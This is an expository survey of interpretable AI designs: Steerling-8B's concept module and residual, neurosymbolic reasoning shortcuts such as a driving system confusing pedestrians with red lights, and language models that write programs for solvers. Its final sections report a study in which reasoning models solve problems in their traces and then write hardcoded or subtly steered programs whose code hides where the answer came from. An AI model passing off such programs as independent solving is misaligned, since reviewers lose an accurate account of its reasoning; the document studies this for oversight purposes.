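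*Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) shows in a diagram that the last steps of Steerling's computation remove the concept information from the hidden state h and then add it back. Unless somebody edits a concept in between, the output layer receives the same h it would have received without the module. So Steerling's concept layer is not strictly a bottleneck, since anything the transformer puts into h can reach the output layer.

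### The price of closing the bottleneck

Guide Labs first planned a closed design. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes a module with no residual, so the output layer receives only k + u. Madsen and colleagues later compared designs with and without the residual in models with about a billion parameters. Without it, concepts account for 100% of every prediction by construction. But validation loss, the error on text held back from training, was higher, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short passage from four options, levelled off near 0.31 instead of 0.36. Guessing would score 0.25, so the closed model lost almost half of the improvement over guessing. The researchers judged this loss of performance too large and kept the residual.

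The finished model seems to depend on its residual much less. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two results are compatible because training randomly blanked out part of the residual, 10% at first and 30% later, so the model was trained to work with some of it missing. Learning language with no residual from the start is evidently harder.

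Even the closed design would have been only partly closed, because the 100% includes the unknown concepts. The final model allows up to 32 known and 128 unknown concepts per position. The choice of which ones are active can alone carry almost 1,800 bits, whereas picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes fewer than 17. The HellaSwag loss therefore comes from a fairly wide bottleneck. A model restricted to the named concepts would probably lose more accuracy, as the bird classifier did when its concept list shrank to 22.

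### How much the concepts carry

On held-out text, the concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to a token's score, and the residual for 12.4%. After Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions, the concepts' share rose to 89.3%. The arithmetic alone would not have kept the residual's share this small, so training clearly pushed most of the signal out of it.

This measure counts named and unnamed concepts together, so a model that sent nearly everything through its unnamed concepts could do just as well on it. In the landlord example, the two concepts together supply 81% of the score for "deposit", but the named one supplies only 50%. Instruction training also made the two groups harder to tell apart, raising a measure of their statistical overlap, which should be low, from 1.55 to 2.86.

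The concepts can also supply most of a word's score but have little effect on which word the model chooses. Suppose the concepts add 18 points to both "approve" and "refuse", while the residual adds 2 to one and 1.5 to the other. The concepts supply at least 90% of each score, but the residual alone determines which word the model writes. An overseer who cares about a particular choice should compare what the concepts and the residual each add to the two candidate words instead of relying on the average share.

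### The cost at scale

Madsen and colleagues trained left-to-right and diffusion models, with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. Loss fell slightly faster with compute in the models that had the module, contrary to a common worry that the performance penalty for readable models grows as they get larger. For left-to-right models, loss was proportional to compute to the power −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it. For diffusion models, the exponents were −0.053 and −0.072. These fits imply that, over a thousandfold increase in compute, the ratio of the concept models' loss to that of the ordinary models falls by about 7% for left-to-right models and 12% for diffusion models.

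The researchers don't treat this as a benefit of concepts, because the smallest models are at an unusual disadvantage. The concept list is the same length at every size, so the module takes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling. They conclude only that the module imposes a small, fixed penalty that doesn't compound. The trend from the small models also predicted Steerling's loss fairly well, though the actual loss was worse than predicted (2.72 against 2.61).

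The trend is decent evidence against a growing penalty, but it doesn't measure the penalty at 8 billion parameters. Measuring that would require training a version of Steerling without the module on the same data. Madsen and colleagues instead compare Steerling with other developers' models, which used 2 to 16 times more compute.

| Model | Base version, average of 7 tests | Instruction-trained version, average of 6 tests |
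|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not tested |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base version of Steerling scores within about 11% of its peers' average, which is respectable given that it had less training. The instruction-trained version scores about 26% below its peers. These figures don't show how much of either gap comes from the concepts, because the shorter training and ordinary mistakes could also have contributed. For example, Madsen and colleagues report hiding too much of the text late in training, which lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test to about a quarter below its peak before they corrected the problem.

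### Training the concepts to be usable

Madsen and colleagues argue that tools applied to a finished network are used to recover something its training never created. Such a tool may find information about a concept that the network holds but doesn't use. In Steerling, every concept lies on the path to the output, and training ties its value to a pre-existing label. The researchers don't claim that people can understand the whole model, and they accept that leakage is still possible. If it occurs, the sum would show a concept's effect correctly but under a misleading name.

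*Steerling-8B*, a short forum post about the release, objects that training a model on the same signal people use to inspect it may make it look interpretable without its concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. As stated, this is too strong, because changing a concept's value does change the scores. But the worry about appearances is reasonable, because training rewards the model for detecting which concepts are present in a passage, and a model can do that well even when other factors determine which word it chooses.

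Steering is a more demanding test of the interface. To steer Steerling towards a concept, Guide Labs adds the concept's embedding to the hidden states in several of the transformer's layers, below the concept module. The effect depends on how the transformer responds, which the exact sum doesn't cover. The first attempt, late in the main training run, went poorly. A language model scored the output from 0 to 2 on how strongly the concept appeared and on quality. Steering scored 1.07 for concept strength and 0.97 for quality, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active in the module, however strong the steering.

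The researchers attributed the problem to the model never having encountered an injected concept in training. They added four short training phases that rewarded it for activating the injected concept and for favouring words associated with it. The final base model scored 1.25 and 1.06, which combined are roughly level with prompting. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) reports a separate test on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, in which steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371. These results support the claim that training can produce a usable control, but they also show that having a named direction in the model was not enough by itself.

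In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single direction that, when injected into an ordinary language model, steers it towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of directions that each steer towards one task but together steer towards an unrelated one. These results are a reason to test combinations of Steerling's concepts directly instead of assuming that their effects add up inside the transformer, although the results aren't about Steerling itself.

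The most critical outside evidence comes from medicine. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave the base version of Steerling patient cases and asked it to flag dangers such as harmful drug interactions. Of 132 hazards in cases written by a physician, it caught 47 and missed 85. The researchers then picked the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard and overwrote their values in the concept module. Their best setting, which switched those concepts off, corrected 17 misses but made 25 correct answers wrong. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 misses and made 29 correct answers wrong, a statistically indistinguishable result.

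This was one task, and a base model with no instruction training was poorly suited to it. The 20 concepts were also weak candidates, since their average activation was 0.053 when the model caught a hazard and 0.051 when it missed one. That small difference is still informative, because most of Steerling's named concepts are topics, and a reply that warns about a drug combination has the same topic as one that calls it harmless. The transformer has to tell the two situations apart before the concept module runs. A doctor who sees "drug interactions" at the top of the concept list learns the reply's topic but still has to check whether the combination is safe.

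## A digit-adding system whose rules are right and whose symbols are wrong

The concepts in the bird classifier and the named ones in Steerling came with labels, so training at least tied each name to examples. Many systems lack these labels because annotating every concept in every photograph is expensive. Instead, the designer writes a rule that connects the concepts to the answer and supplies only the correct answers, and the network must learn the concepts itself. Researchers call systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules neurosymbolic. In these systems, the rule can be correct even when the symbols it uses don't mean what their names suggest.

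### Learning digits from their sums

The standard test is adding handwritten digits. In *DeepProbLog*, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) introduced a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic. They trained a program on pairs of images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each pair was labeled only with its sum, so images of a 3 and a 5 came with the number 8. The generator is a small network that turns an image into ten probabilities, one for each digit. The structure is the pair of digits, and the executor is a one-line rule that adds them.

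The training signal has to pass back through this rule to reach the network. To make that possible, the program calculates the probability of the correct sum:

P(8) = p₁(0)p₂(8) + p₁(1)p₂(7) + … + p₁(8)p₂(0).

Here p₁(3) is the probability the network assigns to "3" for the first image, and p₂(5) is the probability it assigns to "5" for the second. The program can calculate how fast P(8) would rise with each of these probabilities, and ordinary training methods then use those rates to adjust the network. The rate for p₁(3) is p₂(5), because reading the first image as a 3 gives the right sum only if the second is a 5.

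Suppose the second image is a 5, but early in training the network gives it a probability of 0.6 of being a 6 and 0.3 of being a 5. Raising p₁(2) then increases P(8) twice as fast as raising p₁(3), so this example pushes the network towards reading the 3 as a 2. The training signal favours any pair of readings that adds up to 8. Training pairs in which threes appear next to other digits can correct the mistake, but only if there are enough of the right pairs.

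In experiments by Manhaeve and colleagues, the program learned faster and became more accurate than a network that sorted the image pairs directly into 19 possible sums. With a small change to the rule, a program trained on single digits could add three-digit numbers. Such reuse is one of the main attractions of neurosymbolic systems, and it depends on the symbol "3" meaning three.

### A swap that gets every answer right

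Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut as a way of predicting concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts. Let g be the true concepts in an image, α(g) the concepts that the network reports, and β the rule. The network gets every training answer right if

β(α(g)) = β(g)

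for every combination g in the training data. If α also changes any of the concepts, it is a shortcut.

A simple case is "exclusive or", a rule that outputs 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

| True bits | Bits reported | Correct answer | Answer from reported bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
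| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network misreads every bit but still gets every answer right. The correct reading and the swapped one produce the same training score, and more data would not help because the table already covers all the cases.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the problem, counts the possible shortcuts. If the network reads both bits at once, there are 4⁴ = 256 ways to map the four true pairs to reported pairs, and 16 of them always give the right answer. One of the 16 is the correct reading, and the other 15 are shortcuts. If the same network reads each bit separately, only four maps are possible: the correct reading, the swap, always 0 and always 1. The last two fail because they report the two bits in every pair as equal, so the swap is the only shortcut.

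With addition, the same shared reader leaves no shortcut, so the bottleneck does constrain the opaque part of the system. Let r(d) be the digit the network outputs when the true digit is d. Since 0 + 0 = 0, r(0) + r(0) must be 0, so r(0) = 0. Since 0 + d = d, r(0) + r(d) must be d, so r(d) = d. A network that gets the sums right for all pairs of digits from 0 to 9 must therefore read every digit correctly, even though nobody labelled the digits.

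The survey also reports a more general theorem, by Kaifu Wang and colleagues, for rules applied to several images that share one reader. When all the images show the same symbol, the rule must give a different answer for each symbol. Addition meets this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 9 + 9 all have different sums. "Exclusive or" does not, because it gives 0 for both 0, 0 and 1, 1. When the condition holds, a low enough error on answers guarantees a low error on symbols. But the guarantee is fairly weak for imperfect networks. With two images, the bound on symbol errors shrinks with the square root of the error on answers, so reducing the error on sums a hundredfold tightens the bound only tenfold.

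### Rules, data and architecture

The toy lender's rule approves an applicant who has a stable income and either low debt or collateral. It has the same weakness as "exclusive or" because low debt and collateral are interchangeable in it. If the lender trained the network only on past approvals and refusals, the network could swap the two entries on every form without changing any decision.

Even with a good rule, a network can misread the digits if it has too little training data. Suppose the training set for addition contains only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could then read 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the training set removes every shortcut. The sum 5 + 5 = 10 fixes the value of 5, so 4 + 5 = 9 fixes 4 and 5 + 3 = 8 fixes 3, and then 3 + 2 = 5 fixes 2.

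It also matters whether the network reads the digits together or separately. A network that takes in both images at once can report a 3 and a 5 as a 5 and a 3, since the order doesn't affect the sum. In the 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues gave three neurosymbolic systems every possible pair of digits and examined 30 runs of each that fitted the answers almost perfectly. Between 82.9% and 100% of the runs had learned a shortcut. When the researchers made the systems read each digit separately, none did. For "exclusive or" on three bits, the same change cut the rate from 100% to zero. Three bits are safer than two when the same network reads each bit, because flipping all three reverses the answer, so a network that swaps 0 and 1 gets every answer wrong.

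Researchers can look for shortcuts before training a network. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, built a tool that counts the ways of assigning meanings to symbols that fit a given rule and dataset, including the correct one. For "exclusive or" on three bits, it finds 24 assignments if the data cover all eight cases and 192 if there is only one training example. These counts include assignments that rearrange the bits, which a shared reader cannot produce.

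The tool counts only assignments that always turn a given true combination into the same reported one, whereas a real network can spread its probability over several. The survey includes an identifiability result that covers these cases too. If the only consistent assignment is the correct one, then any network that fits the answers perfectly has learned the right concepts. The result assumes that each image shows its concepts unambiguously and that the rule gives one answer for each combination. It also requires an executor like DeepProbLog's, which can't give an answer full probability while the network spreads its own over concepts that lead to different answers.

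*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the question as a constraint puzzle and checks whether the correct assignment is the only solution. In its example with four digits, swapping 1 and 2 satisfies every sum in the data. Ruling out such swaps is necessary but not enough to guarantee a unique solution, because a shortcut can also rotate three or more symbols at once.

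### Pedestrians and red lights

The best-known realistic example comes from BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam photographs with 16,082 training images. A system has to decide whether a car may move forward, stop, turn left or turn right, using 21 yes/no concepts such as "green light" and "pedestrian". In simplified form, one of the rules is

stop if pedestrian or red light.

A network that outputs "red light" whenever a pedestrian appears will still make the car stop. Training only on the correct actions doesn't penalize this mistake, even if the photographs include every combination of pedestrians and lights.

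Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog on these photographs using F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100 and fall with both missed and false detections. Trained on actions alone, the system scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. Adding concept labels to the training raised its concept score to 60.5 and lowered its action score to 68.2. Some of the remaining concept errors occur because the photographs are hard to read, not because of shortcuts. A network trained on full concept labels, and not on actions, reached only 60.3. The fairest estimate of the damage from shortcuts is therefore the gap of about 21 points between the system's concept scores with and without concept labels. For some actions, the system trained without these labels output the same combination of concepts whatever the photograph showed.

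The confusion becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts. Suppose an engineer puts the network in an ambulance and adds a rule that the ambulance may pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrians are on the road. The rule is sensible and anyone can check it. But when a pedestrian steps out, the network outputs "red light" and "no pedestrian", and the ambulance drives on.

Bortolotti and colleagues ran a milder version of this ambulance thought experiment on computer-generated traffic scenes. They trained several systems under the ordinary traffic rules and tested them under a rule with an emergency exception. On a scale from 0 to 1, DeepProbLog's F1 score for actions fell from 0.80 to 0.62. Logic Tensor Networks, which uses a logic with degrees of truth, fell from 0.82 to 0.72. Both had chosen actions fairly well under the ordinary rules while scoring below 0.5 on concepts.

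These averages don't measure how often a vehicle drove at a pedestrian, and ordinary recognition errors account for some of the drop. The readable systems didn't always do worse, either. An ordinary neural network had the largest drop, from 0.93 to 0.47, while one built on CLIP, a large pretrained image model, fell only from 0.90 to 0.81. Still, the result shows that a readable rule doesn't guarantee that its concepts will work under another rule.

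### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. In the worst case, every combination needs a label, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still misread the others. With 21 yes/no concepts there are 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, combinations, though many never occur on a road. Partial labels help less than one might expect. Marconato and colleagues trained three systems on only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network trained on these pairs can confuse even digits with odd ones, because reading an 8 and a 4 as a 9 and a 3, for example, still gives 12. All three systems read each digit separately. The table gives their F1 scores for digits, out of 100.

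| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Some digit labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Pressure to use all digits | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Redrawing the image from the digits | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Labels and pressure | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without any remedy, the systems scored between 85.1 and 99.3 on the sums but identified almost none of the digits correctly. No single remedy fixed this for any of them. Semantic Loss uses the rule only as a penalty during training and leaves the final answer to a neural layer. It never reached a good digit score in the combinations of remedies tested.

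Another approach is to train one network on several tasks that share concepts. On a small dataset of three digit pairs, all three systems scored 0.0 on digits when they learned only sums, and between 37.6 and 78.1 when they learned only products. Learning both raised the scores to at least 98.3.

The tasks need to be chosen carefully. With the two earlier training pairs, 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, a network asked for the sum and whether the first digit is larger can still read 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 4, 3 and 6. A network asked for the sum and the product could swap 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 without changing any answer, so Marconato and colleagues aren't quite right when they state in their survey that these two tasks leave only the correct reading. Asking all three questions determines every digit.

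Designers can also add facts to the rules, such as that a traffic light can't be red and green at once. A system with this rule can no longer report a pedestrian as a red light in a photograph that also shows a green light. It could still report red lights as pedestrians, but an ambulance with that fault would stop unnecessarily, which is a much safer mistake. Designers can't do the same for addition, because any added constraint would change what addition means.

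Architectural constraints work very well for digits because each digit has its own image. A street scene doesn't come divided into separate objects, so the designer needs another tool to find them first, and that tool makes its own errors. According to the survey, researchers have tried four kinds of remedy on the BDD-OIA photographs, including concept labels, and none removed all the shortcuts.

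Large pretrained models could supply concept labels cheaply, and they have probably already learned to tell many everyday objects apart. CLIP's small drop under the emergency rule is consistent with this, although its concept score was no better than DeepProbLog's. The survey cites 2025 tests in which such models misidentified some basic visual concepts, so their labels would also need checking.

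### Making the system uncertain

If nobody can remove a shortcut, the system can at least indicate which concepts are in doubt. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the goal as giving equal probability to every concept combination in a "confusion set", the set of combinations that can't be distinguished using the data. Ordinary neurosymbolic systems usually assign high confidence to one of these combinations without evidence for choosing it over the others.

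*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) gets closer to this goal by training several concept networks that must all give correct answers but are rewarded for predicting different concepts. One network might label both pedestrians and red lights as red lights, while another labels both as pedestrians. Averaging the two gives each label a probability of one half. Predicting different concepts for green lights would lead to wrong actions, so the networks all label them the same way and the average still gives that label a high probability. The method needs no concept labels, and five to ten networks are enough in practice. If people do add labels, they can get by with fewer by labelling the uncertain concepts first.

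A single network that predicts each concept independently usually can't express this kind of doubt. In the "exclusive or" task, if the true pair is 1, 0, the network should give probability one half each to 1, 0 and 0, 1, since both lead to the right answer. If it instead gives each bit a separate 50% chance of being 1, all four pairs get probability one quarter, so half the probability falls on pairs that give the wrong answer. A newer method, NeSyDM, avoids this by filling in the concepts step by step, so that later ones can depend on earlier ones. The survey reports that NeSyDM matches or improves on the ensemble while using only one network.

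Neither method corrects a concept. They show that "pedestrian" is unreliable in this system, which is useful, but the ambulance still needs a reliable way to detect pedestrians. Agreement between networks is also weaker evidence than disagreement. If several networks get the answers right while reporting different concepts, the task has a shortcut, but networks that report the same concepts may all have learned the same shortcut.

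### Why the rules look fine

This failure can occur without deception. In the driving case, the correct report and the false one earn the same reward, and training doesn't depend on what any reader believes. The names "pedestrian" and "red light" are labels for people, so swapping them throughout the simplified stop rule doesn't change its results. The failure also differs from leakage, because the reported digits or bits need not carry any extra information.

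Reading the rules can't reveal the error, because the system that recognizes pedestrians and the one that confuses them with red lights have the same written rules. The error is in α, the link between the world and the symbols, which is not written down anywhere. The rules do show that a confusion is possible, because "pedestrian" and "red light" are symmetric in them. To find out whether it has happened, someone has to compare the reported concepts with photographs.

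That comparison can be quick. If a network always confuses pedestrians with red lights, it will do so in whichever photographs a reviewer checks, so a few dozen street scenes with pedestrians and no red lights would probably expose the error. Testing the network's actions on any number of photographs of the same kind would not expose it.

The fault is harder to find when the system also learns the rule. Suppose the task is to say whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training pairs are even with even, odd with odd, and odd with even. A network could output 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, and learn to subtract the second number from the first. It would get every training case right but output −1 when an even digit comes before an odd one. The survey calls this a joint reasoning shortcut and notes that even accurate concepts don't ensure the system has learned the right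 rule.

A formal check of a fixed rule can give false reassurance. An engineer could validly prove that the car stops whenever "pedestrian" is true. The same proof would hold for the ambulance that reports pedestrians as red lights, because the proof concerns the symbol and not the people on the road.

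## A language model that writes a program and lets a solver find the answer

In the digit and driving systems, a designer wrote the rule once and the network only filled in the symbols. That works when every question has the same form. Questions to a language model vary too much for this, so in another family of systems the model also writes the rules, in a new program for each question. Ordinary software then runs the program, and its output is the answer. The language model is the generator, the program is the structure, and the interpreter or solver is the executor.

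### From a word problem to a program

The approach began as a remedy for bad arithmetic. By 2022, researchers knew that language models did better on word problems if they wrote a chain of thought, the working that leads up to an answer. But a model could set out the right steps and still get the sums wrong. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, had the model write the steps in the programming language Python and left the sums to the Python interpreter. One of their examples asks how much Olivia has left from $23 after buying five bagels at $3 each. A shortened version of the program is

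```
money = 23
spent = 5 * 3
print(money - spent)
```

The interpreter multiplies, subtracts and prints 8. The model's only job is to turn the story into these lines.

With Codex, a model from OpenAI, this method solved 72.0% of a standard set of grade-school word problems, while chain of thought solved 65.6%. Gao and colleagues then replaced one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits. Chain of thought fell to 23.1%, but the programs still solved 61.2%. The gain came mostly from the interpreter. When the model wrote the program but had to work out the result itself, it solved only 23.2% of the original problems.

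Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) took up the same idea in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* because they wanted explanations people could rely on. In ordinary chain of thought, the final answer doesn't have to follow from the steps above it. Their method has the model split a question into smaller questions in English, write code for each, and pass the code to a solver suited to the task. In one example story, Gabrielle has a daughter, Dorothy, and Dorothy has a son, Vincent. The model writes down these two relations, and a small program applies the rule that a daughter's son is a grandson. With Codex, the method beat chain of thought on nine of ten sets of questions. On family relations, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.9%.

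*Logic-LM* applied this division of labour to logic puzzles and exam questions, with four solvers for different kinds of problem. It reported average gains of 39.2% over answering directly and 18.4% over chain of thought.

These figures are dated, and OpenAI withdrew Codex in March 2023. Later comparisons are mixed. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested six newer models on scheduling problems and logic puzzles. Writing a program did worse than answering directly in 15 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. *Language Model Planners do not Scale, but do Formalizers?* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues) found that programs do far better than direct answers on very large block-stacking problems. Some models that wrote programs kept perfect accuracy on problems with as many as 10¹⁶⁵ possible states. Whether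 a program improves accuracy therefore depends on the problem, so the argument for using one for oversight has to rest on what it lets people check.

### What "faithful" covers

All three early systems come with a conditional guarantee of faithful execution. Gao and colleagues guarantee an accurate answer "given the correctly predicted programmatic steps", and *Logic-LM* requires a correct formulation. Lyu and colleagues guarantee that the chain of code explains the answer, but they make no such guarantee about how the model writes the code, a stage they call "still opaque".

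Gao and colleagues introduce their method with an example that shows why the condition matters. A bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 and then 39, and takes back 6 unsold loaves from a grocery store. A model using chain of thought did the arithmetic correctly but subtracted the returned loaves instead of adding them, so it answered 62 instead of 74. A program with the same mistake would also print 62, and the interpreter would report no error.

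Mistakes of this kind are common in formalization. *Logic-LM* describes a puzzle in which GPT-4 confused "above" with "below" and wrote Dan > Eve, a well-formed formula that misstates the puzzle. A translation can also leave out facts that people take for granted. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, together with the fact that Harry read *Walden*. When asked whether Harry gained knowledge, the solver returns "uncertain" because the translation doesn't state that Harry is a person or that *Walden* is a book.

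Several systems let the model use the solver's error messages to revise its program, but this mostly fixes syntax errors. In *Logic-LM*, revision raised the share of GPT-4's programs that would run on one set of logic problems from 79.9% to 85.8%, while the accuracy of those that ran went from 80.4% to 79.9%. A solver cannot detect a wrongly stated constraint. When Amonkar and colleagues examined a sample of faulty programs by hand, they traced 95% of one model's semantic errors to such constraints, such as a meeting window of 9 to 16 that should have been 9 to 18.

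A correct answer doesn't prove that the program is correct either. Lyu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to check the reasoning behind correct answers, and found some that were right by luck. Asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, the model correctly answered "true", but its reasoning included the claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. When a question has only two possible answers, bad reasoning often reaches the right one. The method also doesn't ensure that the English comments agree with the code, so a user who can't program and relies on the comments may misunderstand what the interpreter ran.

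Some answers may not pass through the solver. When a translation would not run, *Logic-LM* fell back on chain of thought. On law school admission questions, only 32.6% of GPT-4's first translations ran, so about two thirds of its answers came from the unverified text that the solver was supposed to replace. Anyone relying on such a system needs a record of which method produced each answer.

The guarantee of faithful execution also sets no minimum on how much of the reasoning the program must contain. Suppose the model works out Olivia's change by itself and writes the program `print(8)`. The answer is correct and the execution is as faithful as before, but the reader can no longer see where the 8 came from.

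### Solving the problem before writing the program

This matters more with reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before they reply and may already have the answer when they start on the program. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examines the traces and programs from 2,000 attempts to see how often this happens and what the programs then do.

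They drew 100 problems from each of four datasets. In Calendar Scheduling, the task is to find a time when everyone is free. In Meeting Planning, it is to plan a route around a city to meet as many friends as possible. ZebraLogic consists of grid puzzles about who owns what, and BlocksWorld problems require a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. The three models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B. The researchers chose them because they needed complete traces, and companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return at most a summary for their closed models.

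The models wrote in two kinds of formal language. In an imperative language, here Python, the program has to spell out how to search for a solution. In a declarative language, it only states what counts as a solution, and existing software does the searching. That software was a planner for BlocksWorld and a solver called Z3 for the other datasets. GPT-OSS and Qwen attempted every problem in both kinds of language, and DeepSeek used one kind per dataset.

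Amonkar and colleagues call text in a trace "solver-like" if it assigns, tests or rules out values for the unknowns in the problem. Restating the question or designing the program doesn't count. A separate language model labelled every paragraph, and its labels matched 103 of a person's 110 blind labels.

Solver-like text appeared in 85% of the traces and made up 24% of all reasoning tokens, although the Python and Z3 prompts included instructions to let the program solve the problem. It included a complete answer in 77% of the traces. DeepSeek used an average of 6,123 tokens per problem on it. On Meeting Planning, the amount nearly tripled from the smallest third of problems to the largest third, where a solver would have saved the most effort.

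Nearly all of the solving in the traces was redundant. Of the 1,791 programs that ran and printed something, only 163, about 9%, took any part of the answer from the trace. The rest searched for the answer themselves. When the trace already contained a complete answer, these programs printed the same one in 88% of the cases that could be compared. The solving also didn't make the programs noticeably better or worse. Among traces for the same problem, having ten percentage points more solver-like text was associated with a 0.7-point change in accuracy, which is indistinguishable from zero.

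The choice of language affected how much of the solving the models did themselves. On Meeting Planning, solver-like text made up 38% of the average trace when GPT-OSS and Qwen wrote Python and about half that when they wrote for Z3. In Python, the model's program has to work out the order of visits, whereas Z3 finds the order itself. A declarative language like Z3's therefore looks better for oversight, but the models were worse at using it. With Z3, 71 of Qwen's 100 Meeting Planning programs produced no output, many because they called functions that don't exist.

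### Four programs for one seating puzzle

Amonkar and colleagues sort programs by how much they take from the trace, and illustrate the categories with a puzzle. Ann, Bob and Cy must sit in chairs 1 to 3, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1. The only valid seatings, from left to right, are Ann, Bob, Cy and Ann, Cy, Bob.

Suppose the model settles on the seating Ann, Bob, Cy in its trace. It could then write any of the four programs below, and each would print that seating. The last column is for the case where the model instead overlooks the rule about Cy in its trace and settles on Cy, Ann, Bob.

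| Program | What it does | Output if the trace is right | Output if the trace is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | Prints the seating from the trace | Ann, Bob, Cy | Cy, Ann, Bob (breaks a rule) |
| Partly fixed | Puts Ann in the chair the trace gave her, then searches for the other two | Ann, Bob, Cy | No solution found |
| Steered | Searches all six seatings under both rules, but prefers those with Bob in the chair the trace gave him | Ann, Bob, Cy | Ann, Cy, Bob (valid) |
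| Independent | Tries all six seatings in a standard order and prints the first that satisfies both rules | Ann, Bob, Cy | Ann, Bob, Cy |

A test that looks only at outputs can't distinguish the four rows when the trace is right. Amonkar and colleagues found the same in the real programs. When the trace had the correct answer, at least 93% of the programs of each kind were correct, including all 26 hardcoded programs they could check.

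A person who reads the code can do better. GPT-OSS wrote one of the hardcoded programs for a Meeting Planning problem, and it only printed four sentences describing the itinerary. Anyone who opened the file would see that it contained no friends' schedules and no search. Partly fixed programs take more care to check, because the reader has to notice that a line such as `ann = 1` isn't one of the clues and then decide whether it follows from them, as it does in this puzzle. Fixing a value can be harmless, and sometimes the formal language leaves no other way to express a condition.

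Steering may be invisible in the code. In one of the study's examples, Qwen wrote a program that tried every departure time and every meeting time and, among equally good plans, chose the earliest, which is a sensible default. Only the reasoning trace shows that the model had already worked out an itinerary, described it as the one "likely expected", and chosen the tie-break that would produce it. A reviewer would probably never discover this with a closed model that returns only a summary of its reasoning. Even a full trace is an incomplete record, since a model may settle on an answer without writing it down.

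### When the trace has the wrong answer

When the trace is wrong, the four kinds of program differ in how often they are correct. None of the 19 hardcoded programs that followed a wrong answer was correct, and only 1 of 13 partly fixed ones was. Both steered programs were correct, because they still checked every condition. Of the 84 independent programs, 32% were correct.

An independent search rescued about a third of these cases, which is valuable but lower than one might hope. In 37 of the 84, the program searched properly and printed the same wrong answer as the trace. The judging model may have missed some subtle inheritance from the trace. A simpler explanation is that the model that wrote the trace and the program misread the question once and carried the misreading into both. If it overlooked the rule about Cy while reasoning, it may well leave `cy != 1` out of the code, and even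 an exhaustive search can then return a seating that breaks the rule. Agreement between a trace and a program is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between two people who read the question separately.

A hardcoded program matters less when someone can check the answer without it. For a calendar, comparing the proposed time with everyone's diary takes a minute, so it hardly matters how the program found it. In Meeting Planning, a user can confirm that an itinerary is possible, but not that no other route would include one more friend. A program that searches every route, unlike a hardcoded one, gives the user reason to believe that no better route exists. The researchers could catch the 19 wrong programs because they had reference solutions, which someone using such a system for real work would not have.

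GPT-OSS wrote 40 of the study's 47 hardcoded programs, all 40 for Meeting Planning in Python. These cases show that a model can write a readable program that leaves out its reasoning, but they are too few and too concentrated in one setting to indicate how often other models would do so.

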